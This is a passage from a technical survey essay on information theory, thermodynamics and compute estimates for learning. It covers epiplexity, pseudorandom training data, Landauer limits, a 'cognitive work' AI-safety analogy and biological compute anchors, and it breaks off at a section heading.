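Training helps by making successful chains more probable and therefore shorter in bits. The time to find a given chain is 2^(its length in bits) multiplied by its number of steps. The number of steps is the same before and after training, so it cancels out when one time is divided by the other:

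log2(speed-up) = bits needed for the solution before training − bits needed after training

The right-hand side is the information that the training data and the solution share. For an ideal learner, which compresses everything as much as possible, this shared information equals the solution's Kolmogorov complexity minus the length of the shortest program that produces the solution when given the data as input. Achille and Soatto call the result "information is speed".

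Suppose a solution takes 50 bits to describe before training and 30 bits after, because the model has learned 20 relevant bits from its data. The search shrinks from about 2^50 candidates to about 2^30, a factor of about a million. A computer that checks a billion candidates a second would need about 13 days before training and about one second after.

The same formula applies to hints. Achille and Soatto calculate that 10 useful bits in a prompt, which might be only a few tokens, could cut the search time by a factor of about 1,000. Two such hints that don't overlap would together cut it by a factor of about a million. If the prompt describes the whole solution, the model only needs to carry it out.

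Training compute doesn't appear in the formula. If one training run uses a hundred times as much compute as another but both raise the probability of the solution by the same amount, the speed-up is the same. Training compute can affect the speed-up only through the information it helps the model extract.

The data also limit the saving. Suppose the training examples and the new problems are independent samples from the same source. The training examples can then help with a new problem only by providing information about the source. If a 100-bit program describes the source completely, the examples can't provide more than 100 bits of help, however many there are.

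This limit implies that learning saves the most time when the world is complicated. Natural language seems complicated enough for learning to save a lot of time. Achille and Soatto cite evidence that the information shared by two adjacent stretches of text grows roughly in proportion to n^0.8, where n is their length. At that rate, stretches ten times as long share about six times as much information.

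They use this relationship to estimate how much training data a model needs, and get only about 100,000 tokens for solutions 10,000 tokens long. They consider this realistic for fine-tuning a model to reason, but a clear underestimate for training from scratch, which today involves trillions of tokens. One reason the estimate is too low is that it assumes a learner that recognises and memorises each useful fact the first time it appears, while real models need to see a fact several times. The training text may also differ from the problems the model later faces.

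The theorem also assumes a reliable way to check answers, which exists for formal proofs but not for most questions about business, politics or friendship. Achille and Soatto call this restriction "admittedly narrow" and leave aside cases where the system must also learn what counts as a good answer. The theorem further assumes that the search divides its time among many unfinished chains of reasoning. Sampling one chain at a time until one succeeds can take far longer, because an unproductive chain might never end. The theorem is therefore better as evidence that stored information can save time than as a prediction of how much time a particular model will save.

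### Success without learning

If stored information saves time, a system with unlimited time doesn't need it. Achille and Soatto give the example of chess, where searching through every possible sequence of moves would eventually find the best move without any training. Training is useful there only because it helps the system find good moves sooner.

If an untrained search needs L steps to solve a problem and a system may use only T, the system must have learned at least log2(L/T) bits. With L = 2^50, that is 20 bits for a limit of 2^30 steps and 10 bits for 2^40. At 2^50 steps the system need not have learned anything, yet its score would be perfect in all three cases.

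Achille and Soatto call a system that succeeds in this way a "savant". They predict that as models and their time limits grow together, learning will first increase and then decline, because brute force becomes feasible. They support this with a mathematical argument and a simplified curve, not with measurements of real models. They propose penalising time during training and judging intelligence by success per unit of time or computation, much as Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by resources. But their warning mainly concerns the computation a system uses to answer, so a large amount of training compute could still be worthwhile if it reduces the computation needed for every later answer.

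### Structure that a limited learner can find

Universal search theory gives the value of stored information but not how much information a real learner can extract from its data. Classical measures of information are little help, because by those measures even AlphaZero's network contains hardly any.

Running a fixed procedure on data can't raise the data's Shannon entropy, and it can raise their Kolmogorov complexity by no more than about the length of the procedure. This makes sense for someone with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of a game and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are as good as the finished network. Anyone else would have to repeat the training before playing well.

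Finzi and colleagues deal with this by limiting the computation available to the learner. They consider every program that can predict a dataset within a fixed number of steps. For each program, they add its length to the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given its predictions. They choose the program with the smallest total. Its length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computation can find. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, which the learner can't distinguish from noise.

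For example, suppose a learner can choose among three programs that predict a 1,000-bit dataset:

| Program | Length (bits) | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which guesses at random | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| B, which uses some patterns | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| C, which uses more patterns but runs slowly | 260 | 350 | 610 |

If C takes too long to run, the best choice is B, so the epiplexity is 200 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500. With enough computation to run C, the epiplexity rises to 260 bits and the entropy falls to 350. A learner with more computation can therefore find more structure in the same data.

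Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method uses the loss curve, which records the network's error on each new batch of data before it learns from that batch. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the area is 3 million bits. If it makes the same drop within the first 10,000 tokens and then stays level, the area is 30,000 bits, because the network soon had no more patterns to learn. If the loss never falls, the estimate is zero. They also vary the size of the network and the length of training to find the best result for a given compute budget.

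The area under the curve is a convenient estimate but not a rigorous one. A second method trains a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" network and adds up the differences between their predictions. The total corresponds to an explicit description of the student, but this method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, though both methods rank datasets by epiplexity in mostly the same order.

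### Creating structure by computation

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computation could create learnable structure. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determined each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They tested three rules, using 100 million tokens of data for each.

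| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models soon learned. Rule 30 produces rows that they couldn't predict at all. Rule 54 produces small patterns that move and collide, so there was always more for the models to learn. The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps to generate the data, so the amount of computation can't explain why only rule 54 created much structure.

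Finzi and colleagues used records of chess games to test whether higher epiplexity helps with other tasks. Some models saw the moves followed by the final position, while others saw the final position first and had to work out the moves that led to it. The second order is harder to predict, and with enough compute it had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that saw the position first did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Both groups saw the same games, so the extra skill came from what the models had to work out. This is only one example, and Finzi and colleagues caution that structure learned from one dataset may be irrelevant to a particular task.

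They also compared text, chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact shade of each pixel. The higher epiplexity of text may help explain why training on it improves performance on a wide range of other tasks.

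More compute usually reveals more structure, but not always. In another experiment with rule 54, some models could write out the intermediate rows before predicting the last one. With little compute, writing out the rows worked worse than predicting the last row directly. Above a certain budget it suddenly worked better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The models had probably learned the short rule and begun applying it one step at a time, so they no longer needed a large collection of facts about moving patterns. This resembles the savant case, except that these models had learned something valuable, the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

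### Training on pseudorandom data

Pseudorandom data are a good test of whether compute itself makes a model more capable. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small random seed into a much longer string. A generator is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from real coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage over guessing. Most cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it.

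Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. By the classical measures, the output contains very little information, because a short program and 256 bits are enough to reproduce it. Finzi and colleagues proved that an efficient learner faces almost the opposite situation. If the output is n bits long and the best efficient test has an advantage of ε, then:

time-bounded entropy > n − 2 − nε

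epiplexity ≤ a constant + nε

If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, nε is 0.001. More than 999,997 of the million bits therefore look random to the learner, and the structure it can find is at most a small fixed amount, however long the output is.

The generator turns 256 bits of apparent randomness into nearly a million, which the classical rule against creating information would seem to forbid, but all it creates is noise. Finzi and colleagues recommend avoiding procedures that are easy to reverse when generating artificial training data, since these add little new information. Rule 15 is easy to reverse and created almost nothing to learn. However, rule 30 created only noise even though it is apparently hard to reverse, so a procedure that is hard to reverse doesn't necessarily create something to learn.

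Suppose a developer trains a large language model on fresh output from the generator. The run would use exactly as much compute as one on the same amount of good text, and it could pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the loss would not fall, and the model would learn nothing that helped it predict the next token or solve any other problem. If the developer repeated the same data many times, the model might memorise some of it, but that would not help it predict output from a different seed.

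Compute does limit how much structure a model can store, because a computation with a fixed number of steps can write only a limited number of bits. But a model can store far less than the limit allows, as this one would. Finzi and colleagues also expect the data to impose a limit, so that the structure a model can extract from a fixed dataset levels off as compute increases.

In principle, a learner with enough computation could find the pattern in the pseudorandom data by trying the 2^256 possible seeds (about 10^77) until one reproduced the string. That search is far beyond any feasible training run. But if someone gave the learner the correct seed and the generator's short program, it could predict all million bits with very little computation.

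## What thermodynamics says about energy spent on learning

Training a model on pseudorandom data uses as much electricity as training it on good text, so high energy use doesn't prove that a model has learned anything. Physics only sets a minimum amount of heat that some steps in learning must release. If real systems ran close to that minimum, the energy used in training would be good evidence of how much a model had learned.

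### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a device has to reset it to 0 without knowing which. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls by one bit. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat:

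least heat per erased bit = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts this Landauer limit at 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at about room temperature (300 kelvin).

Arithmetic can erase information too. Adding 3 and 4 gives 7, but so does adding 2 and 5, so a computer that keeps only the sum cannot recover its inputs. In *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum heat such a computation must release from the entropy of its inputs minus the entropy of its outputs. A computer that kept its inputs could run the addition backwards and would not have to release any heat. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) recounts how Bennett extended Landauer's work to show that computation itself can be reversible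 and release no heat, but that resetting the memory can't.

### The learning inequality

Landauer's principle is about erasing information, but learning means gaining it. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, Goldt and Seifert (2016) derived a limit for a single artificial neuron, the simplest neural network. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and the total determines how likely it is to fire. It has to learn whether to fire for each of a fixed set of input patterns, and the correct answers are as random as coin tosses. Thermal noise makes the weights jitter, a spring-like force pulls them towards zero, and a learning force pushes them towards values that give the correct answers.

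Goldt and Seifert measured learning by mutual information, which is how much the neuron's answer reduces uncertainty about the correct one. They proved that, in matching units:

information learned ≤ increase in the weights' entropy + heat released ÷ temperature

The right-hand side is the total entropy that learning produces. The inequality holds at every moment of training, for any number of patterns and weights, and for any learning rule without feedback.

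If a neuron has one weight and one pattern to learn, and the learning force builds up steadily to a strength of 4 in the model's units, the neuron ends up answering correctly about 97% of the time, which amounts to about 0.8 bits out of a possible 1. The paper's formulas give the heat for different build-up times, with those times measured in units of the time the weight naturally takes to settle.

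| Build-up time | Heat released (multiples of k_B × T) | Information learned | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 8 | 0.8 bits | 7% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.8 bits | 27% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.8 bits | 66% |

Efficiency is the information learned divided by the entropy produced, and the inequality means it cannot exceed 100%. The neuron learns the same thing in all three cases, but it releases 50 times as much heat when it learns instantly as when it learns slowly.

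Because the correct answers were random, this neuron could only memorise them. In *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, Goldt and Seifert (2017) instead took the answers from a "teacher" network that followed a fixed rule, and measured how well a "student" neuron predicted the teacher's answers to new inputs. A student that is wrong on 11% of new inputs has half a bit of information about each of those answers. Goldt and Seifert proved, for one weight and for very large numbers of weights, that this information can't exceed the entropy produced per weight. The limit therefore applies to generalisation as well as memorisation, at least in this model.

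Both inequalities set only an upper limit on how much a neuron can learn for the entropy it produces. A neuron that produced very little entropy can't have learned much, but producing a lot doesn't show that it learned anything.

### The accounting boundary

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, extend the argument from a single neuron to learning agents in general. They ask how many bits of information an agent can gain about its environment per joule. They call this information epiplexity, but define it as the mutual information between the agent's memory and the hidden settings of its environment, not as the length of a program. For a robot in a maze, the hidden settings might be the positions of the walls.

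They begin by restating the Goldt–Seifert inequality as a limit on how much information the agent's memory gains about its data. The agent learns about the environment only through those data, so it can't gain more information about the environment than about the data. Finally, they assume that the agent works in a closed cycle, reusing the same memory so that the memory's entropy doesn't change from one episode to the next. The entropy term then disappears, which leaves:

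new bits about the environment ≤ heat released ÷ (k_B × T × ln 2)

At room temperature, the ceiling is about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. The exact form of the starting inequality depends on how one models the learner and which parts of the system one includes.

Takahashi and Hayashi also give a counterexample that shows why the cycle has to be closed. An agent receives a blank memory register, with every bit set to 0. Wherever the environment has a 1, the agent flips the matching bit in the register. If the environment is 1011, the register changes from 0000 to 1011. Repeating the operation would restore the zeros, so it is reversible, and the agent can make the heat as small as it likes by working slowly enough. The agent has still gained four bits about its environment, and the same method works for a register of any size.

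This works only because the register was blank. If it had held unknown random bits, flipping some of them would have produced another random string, which on its own reveals nothing about the environment. Blanking a used register means erasing it, which takes at least the Landauer limit of energy per random bit. In the counterexample, that energy was used before the register crossed the accounting boundary, which separates the energy one counts from the energy one ignores. If the boundary includes the erasure, the ceiling applies again. The heat also approaches zero only as the time taken becomes infinite, so Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting bits per second along with bits per joule.

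The boundary also matters in practice. Downloading a trained model onto an empty drive adds a large amount of information for very little energy, if we don't count the energy used to train the model. A low energy figure is therefore evidence of efficient learning only if the system didn't receive the results of earlier work from outside the boundary.

### How far real training is from the limit

Consider a model with 10^12 weights of 16 bits each, trained with 10^26 FLOP. The weights take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits of memory. Clearing that memory, so that it can hold them, costs at least:

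1.6 × 10^13 bits × 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 5 × 10^-8 joules

This is enough energy to lift a one-milligram weight by half a centimetre.

Real chips use far more. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which is 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. For Nvidia's newer B200, the cloud company Verda lists a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at a maximum power of one kilowatt, or about 0.44 picojoules per FLOP. But Litowitz and colleagues report that clusters achieve only 45–55% of their peak speed, which would roughly double the energy per operation if the chips still drew full power. One picojoule is therefore a reasonable round figure for the chips alone:

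10^26 FLOP × 10^-12 joules per FLOP = 10^14 joules

That is about 28 gigawatt-hours, or a little more than a day's output from a one-gigawatt power station. It is about 2 × 10^21 times the minimum energy needed to store the weights.

However, the minimum energy for storing the weights leaves out the erasures during training, when the chips constantly overwrite intermediate results. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) assumes that a conventional digital chip erases 16 bits per operation. On that assumption, the minimum for the whole run is about 5 million joules, or 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

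One can also count only the training text. This run would process about 17 trillion tokens by the standard rule for training compute. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits.

| What the chips erase | Bits | Landauer minimum (joules) | Actual energy ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the final weights | 1.6 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^21 |
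| Training text | 2.8 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^-7 | 1 × 10^20 |
| 16 bits per operation | 1.6 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^7 |

About 14 of the 21 orders of magnitude therefore come from the number of intermediate results, and the other 7 from chips that release more heat per operation than the Landauer limit requires. Litowitz and colleagues found a similar gap for inference. They estimate that generating a token takes about 1.8 joules, roughly 5 × 10^19 times the Landauer minimum for the 12 bits they assign to it.

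At the Landauer limit, 10^14 joules would be enough for about 3.5 × 10^34 bits, but the weights can hold only 1.6 × 10^13, so memory size limits learning long before thermodynamics does. With a gap this large, energy is almost useless as a measure of how much a model has learned.

Lower energy use doesn't imply less learning. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, so an identical training run would need a little over a third as much energy three years later. At that rate, chips would take about 50 years to reach the thermodynamic minimum for 16 bits per operation. Until they approach it, differences in energy between runs will mostly reflect the hardware and the number of operations.

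Takahashi and Hayashi calculated the bits saved per joule of extra training energy for two language models from the Pythia family, both trained on the same text. On a test of word prediction, the model with 1 billion parameters needs 2.98 bits per token, compared with 3.44 for the one with 410 million. Over a billion tokens, the larger model would save about 450 million bits. Training it took about 4.4 billion more joules, assuming 4 picojoules per FLOP, so the gain was about 0.1 bits per joule.

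This ratio is also about 21 orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic ceiling, but it depends on the length of the test. On a test of ten billion tokens, the same two models would give 1 bit per joule. Like intelligence per watt, the ratio can be used to compare systems under fixed conditions, but it doesn't measure how much information a model contains. Takahashi and Hayashi also note that larger training runs bring diminishing returns because of algorithms and engineering, not because they are approaching a thermodynamic limit.

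### Memory, arithmetic and data

Most of the gap comes from erasures that may not be necessary. Tkachenko studied an idealised machine that computes without logic gates. Each number in the neural network is the position of a physical part, and springs connect the parts of one layer to the next. When the input changes, the parts settle into the one arrangement that leaves every spring relaxed, and the positions in the last layer are the network's output.

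The spring network has only one resting arrangement for each input, so an operator who changed the input slowly enough would lose no energy. A digital memory cell, by contrast, has two stable states, and the Landauer limit comes from erasing the record of which one it was in. At the fastest useful speed, the spring network would need about k_B × T of energy for each dimension of its widest layer, regardless of how many multiplications a digital chip would need for the same calculation.

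Training this machine requires a minimum amount of energy, however slowly it is done. Setting each parameter takes at least a few times k_B × T, so 10^12 parameters need at least roughly 10^-8 joules, close to the minimum for storing the digital model's weights. Tkachenko concludes that the energy thermodynamics requires for such a network depends more on its memory than on its arithmetic. He tested the theory by simulating a network with 1,510 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Learning failed when the energy available per parameter fell to about the level of thermal noise.

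These limits apply to an ideal material and exclude the energy needed to hold the weights in place after training. The theory also doesn't cover attention, which most language models use. Copying a trained digital model takes almost no energy, but a physical network like this would have no equally efficient way to transfer what it had learned.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues analysed a conventional digital computer performing one of the simplest kinds of learning, fitting a straight line through the origin, where only the slope has to be learned. They assume that the computer erases its data and keeps the result, so the minimum energy it needs depends mainly on how much data it processes. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, each data point (an x and a y) has about 52 bits of entropy if the signal in y has four times the variance of the noise.

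A thousand points therefore require erasing about 52,000 bits, and a million points about 52 million. The additional data reduce the typical error in the slope by a factor of about 32, which adds only about 5 bits of information about it. Roughly 90% of the erased bits come from the precision with which the computer stores the data. Less noisy data require slightly less erasure, because y is then easier to predict from x. These figures leave out intermediate results, so the true minimum is higher.

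The two studies suggest different energy requirements because they assume different machines. A conventional computer clears its registers after every example, while the spring network can move smoothly from one example to the next. In both cases the minimum energy depends on what the machine must write or erase, which may have little to do with how well it performs afterwards.

### Performance and future use

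*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) argues that entropy production doesn't directly determine final performance. Training moves the population of models that could arise from different random starting points through the space of possible settings. Entropy production is the average squared speed of this movement, added up over the run. If every model moves one unit in a straight line at a steady speed, in one unit of time, entropy production is 1. If every model instead moves two units forward and one unit back in the same time, also at a steady speed, entropy production is 9, even though the final models are identical.

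Okanohara expects wasteful training to be unstable or to produce results that are hard to reproduce. Some apparent waste may be useful, because random movement can help a model escape from a poor solution. The "entropy production" in this theory is a geometric quantity rather than the heat that chips release, so the theory supports the same conclusion about joules only by analogy.

Other limits on learning don't involve energy. *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (Kobayashi and Dechant, 2026) derives a limit on how quickly a network's weights can gain information about the process that generated its data. The limit depends on how strongly that process affects the training updates and on how noisy those updates are. In a test with a single parameter, the actual rate peaked very close to the limit, so statistics limited the speed of learning, at least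 in that example. The peak rate would be higher with larger batches of data and lower with noisier data.

A model can also gain information that it never uses. Sudo (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Learning*, defines the value of a memory by comparing how much physical work a device could extract from future tasks with and without reading it. The device without access may choose a new strategy, so the value counts only the work that the device couldn't extract without the memory. Sudo proves that a memory can gain any number of bits, about both its training record and the world, without gaining any value. For example, a device might store accurate rainfall records when all its future tasks are about metal prices.

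A memory that is worthless for one set of future tasks may be valuable for another, and its value also depends on what else the device can access and how much work it can spend during a task. Sudo's results prove that worthless learning is possible, but they don't show how common it is in real models, because they concern specially constructed devices and, as Sudo states, are not a theory of statistical generalisation.

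### Cognitive work

The 2024 essay *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* defines cognitive work as directed changes to the world's information that are unlikely to occur by chance, and cites Yudkowsky's optimisation power as a similar idea. It compares a trained model to a boulder on a hillside, which can do work by rolling down because of where its atoms are. The model can do cognitive work because of how the bits in its weights are arranged. Training is like pushing the boulder uphill, since it puts the weights in a state of very low entropy, one that would almost never arise by chance. The model then does cognitive work whenever it answers a question or helps someone make a decision.

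The essay offers the comparison to explain AI safety. Engineers surround a nuclear reactor with strong controls because conditions inside it are far more extreme than the human body can withstand. The essay suggests that people may need similar protection from large concentrations of cognitive work, which could change society faster than they can understand.

One commenter thought the analogy was superficial. Thermodynamics is useful because work obeys known laws, and the commenter doubted that cognitive work does. Algorithms can be copied, for instance. Raising a second boulder takes as much energy as raising the first, but copying a trained model takes almost none. If the weights store work, a developer can double the stored work using almost no energy, which seems to be a serious problem for the analogy. Copying doesn't violate any physical law, but the minimum energy it requires depends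 on the number of bits, not on how useful the model is.

The commenter also pointed out that a password can unlock a great deal of optimisation. This is less of a problem, because the password doesn't supply all of that optimisation, just as a small push that releases a large boulder doesn't supply all the energy.

The third objection concerned a model trained on random labels from a cryptographic generator. Training could put as much optimisation into this model as into one that might transform society, and its weights would be just as unlikely to arise by chance. The model trained on random labels would still be useless.

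The author replied that the missing laws are those of information theory. Getting physical work from a store of energy requires a chain of physical connections between the store and the thing to be moved. Similarly, getting cognitive work from a model requires a chain of mutual information between the question being asked and the model's predictions. The model trained on random labels has no such chain to any question that people want to answer. The author compared it to a power plant made of dark matter, whose energy nobody could use.

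One example is a chemistry question with four possible answers, A to D, which seem equally likely to the person asking. A model given only the four letters can't help. If the prompt includes the question and the model has learned chemistry, its reply might rule out C and D. The person's uncertainty then falls from 2 bits to 1, so the model has supplied 1 bit of information.

This reply explains why the model trained on random labels is useless, but it also changes what the measure applies to. Low entropy is a property of the weights, whereas the 1 bit of help in the chemistry example also depends on the question, the prompt and what the person already believed. A model that wrongly ruled out the correct answer would also reduce the person's uncertainty by 1 bit. The author acknowledged that a model only approximates the truth and that its biases affect which way it pushes people's beliefs.

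Another commenter suggested using a version of Kolmogorov complexity that accounts for running time, which would treat pseudorandom data as random and reflect the fact that copying takes little computation. The author saw no need for this and insisted that cognitive work is literally work. Someone else agreed, arguing that reducing the weights' entropy requires a minimum amount of physical work. But for the model with 10^12 weights, that minimum is at most about 5 × 10^-8 joules, and it would be the same for a useless model whose weights were equally unlikely to arise by chance.

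The author had no mathematical model and no clear answer about how to measure cognitive work. A physicist can calculate a boulder's stored energy from its mass and height before it moves, but nobody can calculate from the entropy of a model's weights how much help the model will give. People have to ask it questions and check the answers instead.

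## Comparing brains, evolution and machines by total computation

Unlike energy use, a count of operations doesn't depend on how efficient the chips are. If someone could also count the operations in a brain, they could compare people and machines directly.

The strongest version of this idea is that brains and neural networks can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, with their positions determined by the total computation spent on training them. *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power*, a 2022 LessWrong post by jacob_cannell, argues for this claim. If it is true, a person and an AI model with the same total training computation should be about equally intelligent.

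The claim depends on three premises. Learning must be general, so that more of it improves a system at nearly everything. Architectures, the ways networks connect their parts, must be roughly interchangeable, so that a brain and an artificial network get similar results from the same amount of computation. And a person's experience since birth must count as training in the same sense as a model's training does.

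### Estimating the brain's computation

Since a brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, researchers estimate how many a computer would need to do the same job. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, which scientists understand better than most of the brain. As Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec's 1988 book put the whole brain at about 10^13 operations per second and forecast human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

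Moravec compared the computation needed to run a mind, which can be far less than the computation needed to create one. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's speed. One is to count the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses Carlsmith's figures of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each crossed by a signal about 0.1 to 2 times per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to model each signal, the total is between 10^13 and about 10^17 FLOP per second, the range Carlsmith finds plausible. Carlsmith gives less weight to Moravec's method of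 scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

Another method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that either. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more computation than this.

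Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Both figures are estimates of how much would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Three A100 chips have a combined rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

The choice of unit can also change the ranking. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* measures how quickly a system moves information around a network, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS and the supercomputer Sequoia, which then held the record, at 2.3 × 10^13. By that measure, the brain was roughly one to thirty times as powerful as Sequoia. But measured in FLOP per second, the K computer, from the same generation, could perform 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's central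 figure for the brain.

### The lifetime figure

Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological quantities as starting points, or anchors. The simplest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows from birth to peak productivity, which she takes to be about 32 years, or a billion seconds:

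10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The evolution anchor covers every animal brain since the first neurons appeared. Cotra puts that period at about 10^16 seconds. She assumes that a typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs the equivalent of about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second:

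10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The two totals are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and both depend on uncertain inputs. Each row of the table below changes one assumption. The last two rows replace Cotra's population of worms with an estimate of 10^25 neurons alive at any time over a billion years, from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012).

| Anchor | Assumption | Total (FLOP) |
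|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Cotra's inputs | 10^24 |
| Lifetime | 16 years of learning, not 32 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Lifetime | Brain at 10^13 FLOP per second | 10^22 |
| Lifetime | Brain at 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^26 |
| Lifetime | Brain at 10^21 FLOP per second | 10^30 |
| Evolution | Cotra's inputs | 10^41 |
| Evolution | 10^20 worms | 10^40 |
| Evolution | 10^22 worms | 10^42 |
| Evolution | 10^25 neurons, very simple model of each (1,000 FLOP per second) | 3 × 10^44 |
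| Evolution | 10^25 neurons, electrically realistic model of each (1.2 million FLOP per second) | 4 × 10^47 |

Halving the years of learning hardly matters to the lifetime figure, because almost all of its uncertainty comes from converting brain activity into FLOP. The same conversion causes much of the uncertainty in the evolution figure. The conversion is uncertain because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters to intelligence.

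Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to bound the evolution figure using energy. They assumed the average animal got no more computation from a joule than a human does, and calculated upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. Using the Landauer limit instead gives a bound 4 to 6 orders of magnitude higher. The tighter bounds still rely on a FLOP figure for human brains, so they would change if that figure did.

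### Is a lifetime like a training run?

Cotra doubted that 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a machine and, "somewhat arbitrarily", raised the median estimate to 10^27. She then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because none of them had trained a transformative model. This raised the median to about 10^28. So even for the anchor closest to the single-scale claim, she expected machines to need about 10,000 times as much computation as people.

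One of her reasons was that machines learn from far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI's system for the game *Dota 2* trained on about 200 lifetimes. People reach a high level of skill with much less data, so lifetime learning must differ from these training runs in some important way.

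Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language, physical objects and the edges that separate them, which may explain part of the difference. A neural network starts with random parameters and has to learn such things from data. A person's training may therefore have begun long before birth, in which case 10^24 FLOP leaves out some of the computation.

A brain also seems to do much more computation for each second of experience, about 300 times as much as GPT-3 did during training if it runs at 10^15 FLOP per second. A system with a large network and little data may use the same total computation as one with a small network and a lot of data, but there is no obvious reason for them to have the same abilities.

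### Is intelligence one quantity?

Animals provide some evidence that a general ability to learn grows with brain size. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) notes that humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees and spend one to two times as long learning. If each synapse does the same amount of work, a human's lifetime computation is only three to six times a chimpanzee's, yet humans are vastly more capable.

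Davidson also cites a correlation between brain size and IQ: people with 10% larger brains tend to score about 5 points higher. Extrapolated far beyond the range of real human brains, this would make a brain three times as large about 60 points smarter. We would expect such a correlation if extra computation helped with many tasks at once, though it doesn't prove that size is the cause.

Comparisons between brains avoid one problem with the lifetime figure, the uncertain conversion from synapses to FLOP. If the conversion is wrong by a factor of 100, it is wrong for humans and chimpanzees alike, and their ratio stays the same. The ratio between a brain and a machine, however, would be wrong by the full factor of 100. Evidence that bigger brains are more capable is therefore much stronger support for a scale for brains than for a shared scale for brains and machines.

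Davidson points out that this evidence depends on treating intelligence as one-dimensional. Machines have large advantages in memory, speed, consistency and the amount of data they can learn from, and people may have equally large advantages elsewhere, because evolution and lifetime learning trained them so differently. Even among language benchmarks, Davidson expected some to need about 10,000 times less training computation than others. If tasks differ by that much, "human-level" can't be one point on the scale, because a model might pass the human level in one subject with far less computation than in another.

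### Are architectures interchangeable?

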